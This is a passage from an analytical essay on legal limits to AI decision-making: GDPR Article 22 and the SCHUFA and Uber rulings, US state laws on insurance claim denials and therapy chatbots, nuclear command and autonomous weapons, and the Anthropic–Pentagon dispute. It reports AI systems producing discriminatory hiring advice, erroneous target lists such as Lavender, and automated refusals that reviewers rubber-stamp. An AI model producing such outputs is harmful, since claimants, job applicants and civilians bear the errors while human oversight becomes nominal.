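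The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 spread the milder rule. It covered significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated someone's creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work. Explaining its draft in 1992, the European Commission warned that a computer's output has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so officials might give it too much weight. The drafters therefore foresaw rubber-stamping but restricted only decisions with no human involvement.

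The rule had little effect for two decades. The legal scholars Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave wrote in 2017 that authorities had rarely enforced it and that organisations could easily get around it.

The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018. Article 22, as reproduced in GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lawyer's guide, Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, links the rule to human dignity because it protects people from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision".

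The rule has three exceptions. An organisation may let a machine decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The organisation must then provide safeguards. These may include a right to have a human intervene, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*.

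The exception for national law matters most to a welfare office because it lets a parliament authorise what Article 22 otherwise forbids. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 already allowed "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" to decide benefit claims. Germany has allowed fully automated administrative decisions since 2017 where another law permits them and officials have no discretion. Sweden's general administrative law has listed automated decisions as an ordinary option since 2018.

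The European ban did not stop the Swedish town of Trelleborg from using software to decide applications for income support. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, reported in 2019 that the town had cut the caseworkers handling these applications from eleven to three.

### What the word "solely" leaves out

An organisation that can't use an exception can avoid the ban by adding a person to the process, because the decision is then no longer based solely on automated processing. By contrast, Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain uses even if a person approves each decision.

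European privacy regulators tried to close this gap in 2018, warning in joint guidelines that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". For the review to be more than a "token gesture", the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

An officer who confirms four hundred refusals an hour would probably fail this test. She may have the authority to overrule the AI, but nobody can consider all the relevant data in nine seconds. In the EU, her refusals may well count as solely automated, so the office could be breaking the law.

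It is hard to tell how closely an officer reviewed a case. The claimant receives a letter with the officer's name on it, but the letter doesn't show how long she spent on the file. To apply the test, a regulator needs the office's logs, its staff's caseloads and a record of how often they disagree with the system. The guidelines don't set a minimum review time or rate of disagreement.

In 2021, Reuben Binns and Michael Veale described another difficulty, which is that many systems sort cases before anyone looks at them. If an AI approves 70 of every 100 claims and sends the other 30 to an officer, a person makes every refusal, but the AI alone chooses which claimants risk one. Whether Article 22 applies depends on whether the sorting itself counts as a decision.

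Regulators have also put much of their effort into explanations. The Berlin authority fined a bank €300,000 in 2023, and the Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025, because neither had properly explained its automated refusals of credit-card applications. Companies can correct this failure by explaining their refusals better, without returning any decisions to people. This supports Hartzog's criticism that privacy law mostly prescribes steps for organisations to follow.

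### Judges look behind the signature

European courts have done more to extend the ban. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to lenders. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it explained its methods in general terms but kept the details secret, and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

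This argument would have left her with no useful remedy. The lender could say that its staff had made the decision, and it couldn't explain the score. SCHUFA could, but it would have had no duty to because it had made no decision. The court rejected the argument and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case.

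The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. Until then, companies could argue that it applied only when someone objected, because the article describes a "right".

The judgment moves the ban closer to protecting real human control. Suppose a welfare office buys risk scores from a vendor, and officers refuse 98 of every 100 claimants whom the vendor scores as high-risk. By the court's reasoning, the vendor has probably made a decision about those claimants, even if officers sign the letters. If officers refuse only 55, the claimants' chances depend far more on the officers. The court gave no percentage at which a score becomes a decision, so for most cases between these two, it is unclear whether the vendor has made one.

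The ban had a restraining effect here, since it reached a form of decision support that looked lawful. But organisations can respond with paperwork. SCHUFA said after the ruling that most of its customers considered the score important but not usually decisive. A lender that wants to stay outside Article 22 has a reason to record other factors in each file, whether or not they affect the decision.

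Rulings from Amsterdam show how much these rules depend in practice on evidence of what a company's staff did. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola sued there, and in March 2021 the district court found that Ola had used a solely automated process to deduct money from drivers for invalid journeys. But it accepted that people had taken part when Uber deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said two employees had to agree to each deactivation.

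The appeal court disagreed about Uber in April 2023. It found that the employees' role in some of the deactivations was "not much more than a purely symbolic act". It also ordered the companies to tell drivers more about automated systems that allocated journeys, influenced pay and scored drivers for fraud risk.

The two courts considered the same dismissals under the same article but reached opposite conclusions about whether people had been meaningfully involved. Rizzo and Whitman would expect this from a vague standard. Here the standard became stricter, but the drivers were supported by a union and a campaign group. A single claimant who has lost her income would find it much harder to spend two years proving that an officer barely looked at her file.

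### Whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Even a reviewer who takes the job seriously may not help much. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials could overrule the algorithm, and some required meaningful human input. He concluded that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them, because they tend to defer to algorithms when they shouldn't and override them at the wrong times.

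Green also makes the licensing argument directly. He thinks human oversight policies legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame that official. He would require agencies to show that an algorithm suits the task and that the proposed oversight works, then submit the plan to public review before using the algorithm.

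He supports his claim about people's abilities with experiments, but his claim about legitimacy is mainly an argument about how agencies behave. Even without an oversight policy, an agency might have adopted the same algorithm and defended it on grounds of cost.

#### Doctors who spent 1.2 seconds

Cigna, an American health insurer, provides a clear example of rubber-stamping. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the two didn't match Cigna's list, the system prepared a refusal, and a company doctor could sign a batch of refusals without opening the patients' files.

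Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that pace a doctor could refuse 3,000 claims an hour, over seven times as many as the officer in the welfare example. The 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with the 50,000 hours they would have taken at ten minutes each.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple tool for paying claims faster and did not use AI. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of them. But patients could still receive a bill.

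Many American states already required a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refused it on medical grounds. The requirement produced little medical judgment, but PxDx isn't a clear case of licensing, because without the requirement Cigna could have sent the same refusals with no doctor's name on them and saved the 100 hours of review.

#### Experiments with reviewers

Recent experiments mostly support Green's pessimism. In one, reported by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so adding a human reviewer did not remove the discrimination.

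Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose job candidates. Without AI, or with an unbiased AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. With a moderately biased AI, their choices shifted towards its recommendations. When the bias was severe, they followed them about 90% of the time. Participants who first took a test of their own unconscious biases made somewhat less biased choices.

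Expertise doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed fictional patients with help from a chatbot. Those who received advice with errors planted in three of the six cases scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for those who received sound advice.

Small features of the task can change how often people object. In a 2025 experiment, Jacob Beck and colleagues gave 2,784 people AI suggestions to check. People who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions than people who only had to mark them. Payment for accuracy had no consistent effect. In the welfare office, a form that requires a written reason for overruling the AI, but not for agreeing with it, would similarly discourage officers from objecting.

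A real case from Pennsylvania is more encouraging. Call screeners in Allegheny County decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, with help from a risk score. A technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that the screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. The screeners had spoken to the caller or read the notes and could look up the family's records, so they had their own reasons to doubt the score.

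A reviewer needs information that didn't come from the machine and enough time to use it. The Allegheny screeners had both, but Cigna's doctors had almost no time. It is still unclear how many cases one person can handle. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) raise the same problem for people who supervise AI agents in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, and note that the right number depends on the task and on how serious mistakes would be. A legal limit on caseloads would therefore have to be different for housing supplements and disability claims.

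### American laws on medical claims and therapy

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but several states have passed narrower bans. Most of those in the table date from 2025, when chatbot therapists and AI denials of medical claims were in the news.

| State law | What it forbids | What it leaves to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nebraska, on medical claims | AI as the sole basis for refusing, delaying or changing care on medical grounds | Recommendations, if the refusal has some other basis too |
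| California, on medical claims (passed in 2024) | AI refusing, delaying or changing care on medical grounds | Recommendations, if a licensed professional decides after considering the patient's history and circumstances |
| Arizona, on medical claims | Refusals on medical grounds without a medical director's individual review | Recommendations, if the director exercises independent judgment |
| Texas, on medical claims | Automated systems making a refusal "wholly or partly" | Administrative support and fraud detection |
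| Nevada, on mental health | Offering AI that is designed to provide professional mental health care | Administrative help for human professionals |
| Illinois, on therapy | AI making therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy with clients | Administrative help, and draft treatment plans that a licensed professional reviews |

Nebraska's law is the closest to Article 22, and an insurer could plausibly comply by having a doctor sign the refusals. California's and Arizona's laws specify what the doctor has to do. A doctor who signs a batch of refusals without opening the files does not consider each patient's history, so these two laws forbid the practice that ProPublica described, but they can prevent it only if someone checks.

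Texas goes furthest on medical claims. Its definition of an automated system includes software that only recommends a decision, so on a plain reading an insurer can't base even part of a refusal on an AI recommendation. This is much closer to a flat ban like "no gas". The rule should also be easier to enforce than California's, because an inspector can check for the software without judging how carefully a doctor reviewed the claim. The exception for fraud detection might weaken the rule, since an insurer could label a doubtful claim as suspected fraud.

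The therapy laws forbid chatbots from treating patients, even if a professional signs off. But these laws depend on what counts as therapy. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the therapy app Ash had blocked users in Illinois. Another app, Earkick, stopped calling its product an "empathetic AI counselor" and called it a "chatbot for self care". People can also tell their troubles to a general chatbot that isn't sold as a therapist. The Illinois ban changed which services companies offered and how they described them, but it may have had less effect on how many people relied on a machine for advice.

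The claims laws are also weak evidence that bans lead to wider bans. Several states already required doctors to review refusals, insurers found a way to comply with little effort, and legislators then adopted stricter rules. Volokh predicts this reaction when people see others flouting a law. However, the 1.2-second figure became public only through a leak from inside an insurer, and an office that keeps no such record, or keeps it secret, might never provoke a stricter law.

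### Britain and the EU revise the rule

Britain kept the GDPR's text when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which received royal assent in June 2025, later replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, according to EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*. The new rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026.

The new articles allow most significant automated decisions and keep the ban mainly for those that use sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. In other cases, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene.

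Subject to these safeguards, a welfare office could let an AI refuse a housing supplement by itself because the applicant earns too much. But a disability claim involves health data, so the stricter rule would apply. Because the 1998 act already let a computer decide benefit claims, the change matters more to British employers, lenders and insurers than to the benefits system.

People can still ask for a human to review a decision, but only after the machine has made it, and many won't. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal when it considered adding one test to PxDx. If 5% of refused applicants in Britain ask for a review, the machine's decision will stand for the other 95%.

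The EU has changed its rules less. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data laws that it presented as a way to cut compliance costs and make Europe more competitive. According to Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, the proposal would allow an automated decision that is necessary for a contract even if the organisation could have made it another way.

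EDRi (2026), a network of civil-liberties groups, objected that the proposal moved Article 22 away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions". The EU's data-protection authorities, EDPB and EDPS (2026), wanted the changes clarified. Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* reports that they also wanted to keep the prohibition in principle.

National governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, then restored the ban's form but left it slightly weaker than before. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a text that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. The Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that the compromise kept a prohibition with limited exemptions. But it also describes a change to recital 38, part of the preamble that guides how courts read the law.

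Regulators have read the contract exception narrowly. If an online lender could reasonably have its staff assess applications, it would struggle to argue that automation is necessary. Under the recital in a May draft by the Council of the EU (2026), the lender could automate the decision even if a person could make it. It would have to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated systems, but it would not have to consider using a person instead. As with the rule that every vehicle must have a driver, the ban's wording would stay the same, but a change elsewhere in the text would let machines do more.

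None of this was EU law by late October 2026. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, but Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the European Parliament had no position yet and faced more than 1,000 amendments. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* attributes a pause in Parliament's work to a split within its largest group. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks on a final text can't start until Parliament agrees its position.

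### Restraint from judges, licence from legislators

Article 22 has had a restraining effect through the courts. Judges extended the ban to credit scores and to dismissals that Uber's employees had approved. They relied on the article's purpose, without any sign that the public had turned against decision support. Their rulings also depended on a few people willing to sue, and on wording loose enough to cover a score or a symbolic review. A more exact ban, such as one requiring only a signature, would have given judges less room to extend it.

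The licensing effect is clearest in the exceptions. Parliaments have used them to authorise automated decisions in tax and welfare offices, and ministers can say these laws comply with European rules. SCHUFA and Uber also argued that people had made the decisions, which confirms that organisations use the word "solely" as a defence. However, they might have automated just as much if the word had never been in the law.

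Lending in the United States and Germany allows a rough comparison. American lenders have never faced a rule like Article 22, though since the 1970s they have had to give applicants reasons for a refusal. Lenders in both countries came to rely heavily on automated scores. German lenders did so for decades under a ban on solely automated decisions before a court treated the score itself as such a decision. For most of that time, the ban seems to have made little difference to how much lenders delegated.

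The British and EU revisions don't fit the licensing view well either. If permitted delegation had gradually made full automation acceptable, its supporters could have argued that people no longer minded it. The Commission instead argued mainly from cost and competitiveness, and it met strong opposition. In Britain the same kind of argument succeeded. The ban's formal limit has therefore been weakest where a government saw an economic reason to loosen it, as the competition argument predicts.

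A firmer answer would need figures from before and after a change in the rules, such as how long officers spend on each file and how often they overrule the system. Nobody seems to have collected these when the GDPR took effect in 2018. Britain's change in 2026 offers another chance to collect them, because the rules loosened there while Article 22 stayed in force in the EU. If British insurers now let AI recommend more outcomes, as well as decide more cases alone, compared with similar insurers in Ireland, that would suggest the old ban had also been restraining delegation that it did not prohibit.

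## Human control of nuclear launch and weapons

Limits on military AI depend mostly on what governments promise and what outsiders manage to learn, because governments keep the details of their weapons secret and nobody could realistically sue over a nuclear launch. Lawsuits, by contrast, let European judges examine how companies used credit scores and dismissed workers.

### Promises about nuclear launch

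The nuclear powers have made different promises about human control. In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France told the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that people would control every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Because it includes "informing", the promise could cover the warning a president receives as well as the order he gives, but the three governments didn't list the actions they considered critical.

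Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment on 16 November 2024. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes them as agreeing to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The commitment doesn't mention the information that would lead to the decision.

A month later, the US Congress declared in its annual defence act that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. The provision is a statement of policy with no penalty. A stricter 2023 bill would have denied federal money to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress didn't pass it.

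The General Assembly's resolution, adopted in December 2025, has the widest scope. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear "command, control and communications systems", which include the sensors, computers and radio links that connect leaders to their weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not by themselves initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons.

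| Commitment | What people must control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French statement (2022) | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise |
| US–China statement (2024) | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise |
| US defence act (2024) | The steps that carry out a president's decision | Statement of policy in a statute |
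| UN resolution (2025) | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Not binding on states |

According to the United Nations, 118 states voted for the resolution, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea were among those that voted against. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* reports that China, India and Pakistan abstained, so none of the nine nuclear-armed states supported it.

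Four of those states had already promised to keep the launch decision under human control. They may have objected to extending that promise to the whole command system, or to the resolution's claim that nuclear disarmament is the only absolute guarantee against nuclear war. Nuclear powers often oppose resolutions that include that claim.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that a UN committee approved a general resolution on military AI by 166 to 5, but the nuclear one by only 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. These votes don't fit well with the expectation among campaigners for red lines that states will agree most easily on the worst cases. However, the general resolution was less demanding. It proposed a consultation, held in Geneva in June 2026, which Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes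 as the first UN gathering on the subject.

That December, the 75 countries in the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control over those weapons, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). The nuclear powers did not attend the meeting.

### What the promises leave to AI

Before a president decides whether to launch, satellites and radars look for missiles, computers combine their data, officers judge whether an attack is real, and advisers present the options. AI could help at every stage. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, says one of the most likely uses is to make command systems more secure and resilient. It says AI could also make early warning faster and better at identifying the type of attack.

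A missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States, so a president might have ten minutes or less to decide how to respond. Suppose an AI system reports with 95% confidence that 200 missiles are on their way and recommends one of three responses. The president would have full formal control, but in Aghion and Tirole's terms he would be a superior with almost no chance of finding out the facts for himself. The US–China statement would allow this arrangement.

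The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov faced a similar problem in September 1983, when a satellite warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. He reported the warning as a false alarm because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. If software had combined the satellite and radar data into a single score, he would have had less information to check that score against.

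AI might also have spotted the false alarm sooner. In *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, Rautenbach (2022) argues that machine learning could reduce human error and bias in a crisis, but that its limitations could also raise the chance of nuclear use "subtly and without warning".

These uses seem to be growing, though the public evidence is mostly plans and official statements. Rautenbach notes that nuclear weapons systems have used automation and basic AI for decades. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) says nuclear-weapon states already use some AI techniques in their command systems, but that modern deep learning would bring more challenges. The Pentagon's plan to link all its forces through a shared network makes AI central to how commanders interpret incoming data. Bringing nuclear command into that network is one of the plan's five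 priorities, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

The Pentagon published this plan in March 2022, four months before the three Western powers made their joint statement, so the statement can't have prompted the plan. The statement might still make the plan easier to defend. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions. Supporters of the licensing view would expect officials to pair support for AI with a limit on it in this way. But Cotton had military reasons to want faster analysis whether or not anyone had promised to keep people in charge of launch.

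### Meaningful human control over other weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In 2013, the campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" to describe what such weapons might lack. It argued that someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is not really in control. To be in control, that person must also understand the weapon and the situation and have time to intervene.

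States disagree about when a person has to exercise control over a weapon. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search two square kilometres for half an hour and destroy any tank it finds. She chose the place, the time and the type of target, but she doesn't know which vehicles the drone will hit. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and her decision to send the drone could meet that requirement. A rule that a person must approve each target would forbid the mission.

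The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and to restrict the rest. In August 2026, its president and UN secretary-general António Guterres called the autonomous targeting of people a "moral red line" that the world was close to crossing (The Standard, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*).

A large majority of governments support international rules on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports a UN committee vote of 156 to 5 in November 2025, with 8 abstentions. Its *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports wider support a year later. But governments have held the main talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any of the 128 member states can block a decision.

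Seven of those states, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiating a binding agreement at the convention's review conference in November 2026. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covered these weapons.

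*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened during the final night. Supporters had begun with a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. By about two in the morning, the draft proposed negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", without specifying whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both the negotiation and the prohibitions. By half past three, delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

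An expert group now has two years to draft the instrument, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement", according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but the result missed Guterres's end-of-2026 deadline for starting treaty negotiations.

Autonomous weapons are already in use and spreading fast, according to the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*. Activists cited by the Associated Press are more cautious, saying that armies have used drones able to strike independently in a few conflicts but not yet on a wide scale. Because no treaty on these weapons exists, neither their spread nor the growth of milder military AI can be a licensing effect of one.

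### What air defence did to the standard

Militaries began to accept weaker human control long before the UN talks started. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts studied 28 air defence systems, which shoot down aircraft and missiles. Militaries have automated parts of this work for decades because a missile can arrive within seconds. Operators gradually became supervisors who watch the system and can stop it.

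Bode and Watts found that these supervisors often couldn't really supervise the system. They might not understand how it identified a target, know enough about what was happening outside, or have enough time to question it. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew. A later Pentagon review found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software.

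The claim most relevant to a ban is Bode and Watts's argument that states made a reduced human role seem acceptable by using these systems for decades without much public debate. A negotiator who now asks what human control normally means will find armies that count a supervisor with a few seconds to object as enough. A judge asking what competent welfare offices normally do would face the same problem.

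Bode and Watts show that practice can lower the standard of human control when there is no ban on fully autonomous weapons. They can't show how far the standard would have fallen if states had banned those weapons in the 1980s. A ban might have made armies define the operator's role more carefully. It might also have exempted air defence, much as Pentagon policy now exempts many supervised defensive systems from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need. Negotiators could then have written the weaker standard into law.

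Armies also have a good reason to automate air defence. A person who checked every incoming missile might let one through, and shooting down a missile usually kills nobody. The lower standard of human control is more worrying if armies apply it to attacks on people, where they often have more time to check.

### When a person approves each strike

AI can take over much of the targeting process while a person still approves each strike, as recent wars have shown. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that a system called Lavender had listed as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that it was a man. According to Abraham's sources, the Israeli army knew from a sample that the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

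One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the review would take more than 6,000 hours. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. In both accounts a person approved the strikes, but the accounts differ over what that person did. A ban on weapons that attack without human approval would not have covered Lavender in either case.

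The American military's Maven system combines data from drones, satellites and other sources to help staff find and choose targets. In a 2024 study for Georgetown University, Emelia Probasco reported that one army unit with about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting operation that needed about 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American officers say that people check what the AI produces. If so, each person may be responsible for a hundred times as much work as before.

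Commanders wanted more targets, and they could make the software look acceptable without pointing to a ban, by describing it as a help to human judgment. But their answers to critics resemble SCHUFA's defence that lenders made the decisions. If a future treaty required only that a person approve each strike, these armies could say they had complied all along.

In Ukraine, jamming has created another reason to delegate. A pilot may lose contact with a drone just before it reaches its target, so both sides have used software that lets the drone finish the attack after a person has chosen the target. Volokh's cost mechanism applies here too, because an army that has paid for a drone able to recognise and follow a tank has already built much of what it needs for one that chooses its own targets.

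### Blinding lasers and the lasers that only dazzle

Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite the 1995 ban on blinding lasers because governments adopted it by consensus, under the same convention, before any army had used such weapons widely. The ban covers laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye. It defines blindness by an eye-test score, so experts can measure whether an injury counts as blindness.

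The ban still allows many other lasers. Armies may aim lasers at enemy sensors even if this incidentally blinds someone, though they must take feasible precautions to avoid blinding people. They may also use dazzlers, which briefly overwhelm a person's vision.

No army is known to have fielded a weapon designed to blind people since governments adopted the ban on blinding lasers in October 1995, the same month the US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser. But armies had shown fairly limited interest in these weapons, because they had other ways to disable soldiers and many officers found deliberate blinding repugnant. Autonomous drones are much more useful, so the ban is weak evidence of whether military powers would give them up.

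The use of laser dazzlers has spread. By 2006, American troops in Iraq were fitting them to rifles to warn drivers who approached checkpoints too fast. In 2018 the United States complained that Chinese personnel in Djibouti had pointed lasers at an American aircraft and slightly injured two airmen's eyes, but China denied it. In 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coastguard ship of temporarily blinding the crew of a Filipino vessel with a military-grade laser.

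The ban on blinding lasers may have helped dazzlers spread by making clear to armies which lasers were lawful. But the Royal Navy had already sent dazzling lasers to the Falklands War in 1982, more than a decade before the ban. At checkpoints, the realistic alternative to a dazzler was often a warning shot or worse. A soldier who dazzles a driver is still using a laser against a person, but the driver survives, so the growth in lasers that the ban allows may have done some good.

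The line also affected how manufacturers built the permitted devices. A dazzler that is safe at 200 metres can injure someone at 5 metres, so some models measure the distance and cut their power when a person is too close. This restraint was modest, similar to embryo researchers stopping before day 14. It depended on engineers being able to test for a physical injury, which they cannot do for an officer's inattention.

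### A line drawn by a supplier

A company that makes AI can also refuse to supply it for the most extreme uses. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best test of this so far. Anthropic makes the AI model Claude and had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

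Anthropic supported military use of AI, within limits. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the armed forces already used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and presented this as a contribution to national defence. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary, but thought current models were too unreliable for them. Like the politicians who settled the test ban and the embryo rule, he defended both the limit and the uses it permitted.

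The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. Within hours of the talks breaking down, OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks and said it had secured similar limits. Competition kept AI available to the military despite Anthropic's refusal, as Kulveit and colleagues would predict, although OpenAI still thought it worth claiming some limits.

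Courts have split over the government's response. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2 to 1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company asked for the rehearing on 13 October. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

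The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A supplier needs some of that ability to enforce limits on use, because contract terms are hard to police on a classified network. If the reasoning stands, a company that builds limits into its software may look more dangerous to a military customer than one that only writes them into a contract. The Pentagon didn't want built-in limits, and such limits work when the customer wants them, as a welfare office might.

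The dispute made the line famous. Before then, few people outside the field had thought about what an AI company should refuse to do for an army, and afterwards the company's rivals had to explain their own terms. It is unknown whether this made anyone warier of using AI for intelligence analysis or targeting support. Both sides favoured those uses, so neither had much reason to raise doubts about them.

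### Launch as a special case

Defenders of the nuclear promises want people to decide on nuclear launch because a mistake could kill millions within an hour and nobody could reverse it. They can reply that preventing one such mistake would make a promise worth having even if armies automated everything else.

States also give up unusually little by making this promise. A welfare office makes thousands of decisions a week, so human review takes a lot of staff time, but a president may never make a nuclear decision at all. NTI doubts that anyone could justify fighting a nuclear war at machine speed, since the weapons exist mainly to deter. Competitive pressure to automate is therefore weaker here than almost anywhere else in military AI, and the nuclear taboo already makes leaders reluctant to use the weapons. However, a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may still want an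 automatic response. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, Perimeter, for this purpose, though the final step reportedly still involved officers.

This reply is convincing about the launch decision. It would fail only if the promise made governments so comfortable with AI warnings and advice that it added more risk of a mistaken launch than it removed. There is no sign of that so far, but the possibility is a reason to prefer the 2022 wording, which covers "informing" the decision, to the 2024 wording, which covers only the decision itself. A president who believed an AI warning and ordered a launch would still have kept the 2024 promise, but the 2022 wording would give critics grounds to ask who checked the warning.

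## How to tell whether a ban slows delegation

A ban on the most extreme delegation directly affects few decisions, so small changes in how people make all the others could cancel its benefit. A simplified model with invented figures shows how small those changes could be.

### A worked example

Suppose a country makes 1,000 kinds of decision, such as granting a housing supplement or setting bail. Each kind has a score for how much real control AI has over it, from 0 if people determine the outcome to 1 if AI does. Twenty kinds score 1.0 and the other 980 average 0.50, so the scores total 510.

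The country then forbids AI to make the twenty kinds of decision alone. Officials sign every decision but properly examine only one in ten, so each of the twenty scores falls from 1.0 to 0.9 and the total falls by 2. If the ban also raises the average of the other 980 scores by about 0.002, the total returns to 510. A licensing effect too small for anyone to notice would cancel the ban's benefit, and a restraining effect of the same size would double it.

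This treats every kind of decision as equally important. If each of the twenty matters fifty times as much as one of the others, the ban is worth 100 instead of 2, and the average elsewhere would have to rise by about 0.10 to cancel it. In general, the break-even rise is

*w* × 20 × *d* ÷ 980,

where *w* is the weight on each extreme kind of decision and *d* is how far the ban lowers its score.

| Weight on each extreme kind | Break-even rise if the ban lowers scores to 0.9 | Break-even rise if it lowers them to 0.4 |
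|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.61 (impossible) |
| 250 | 0.51 (impossible) | 3.06 (impossible) |

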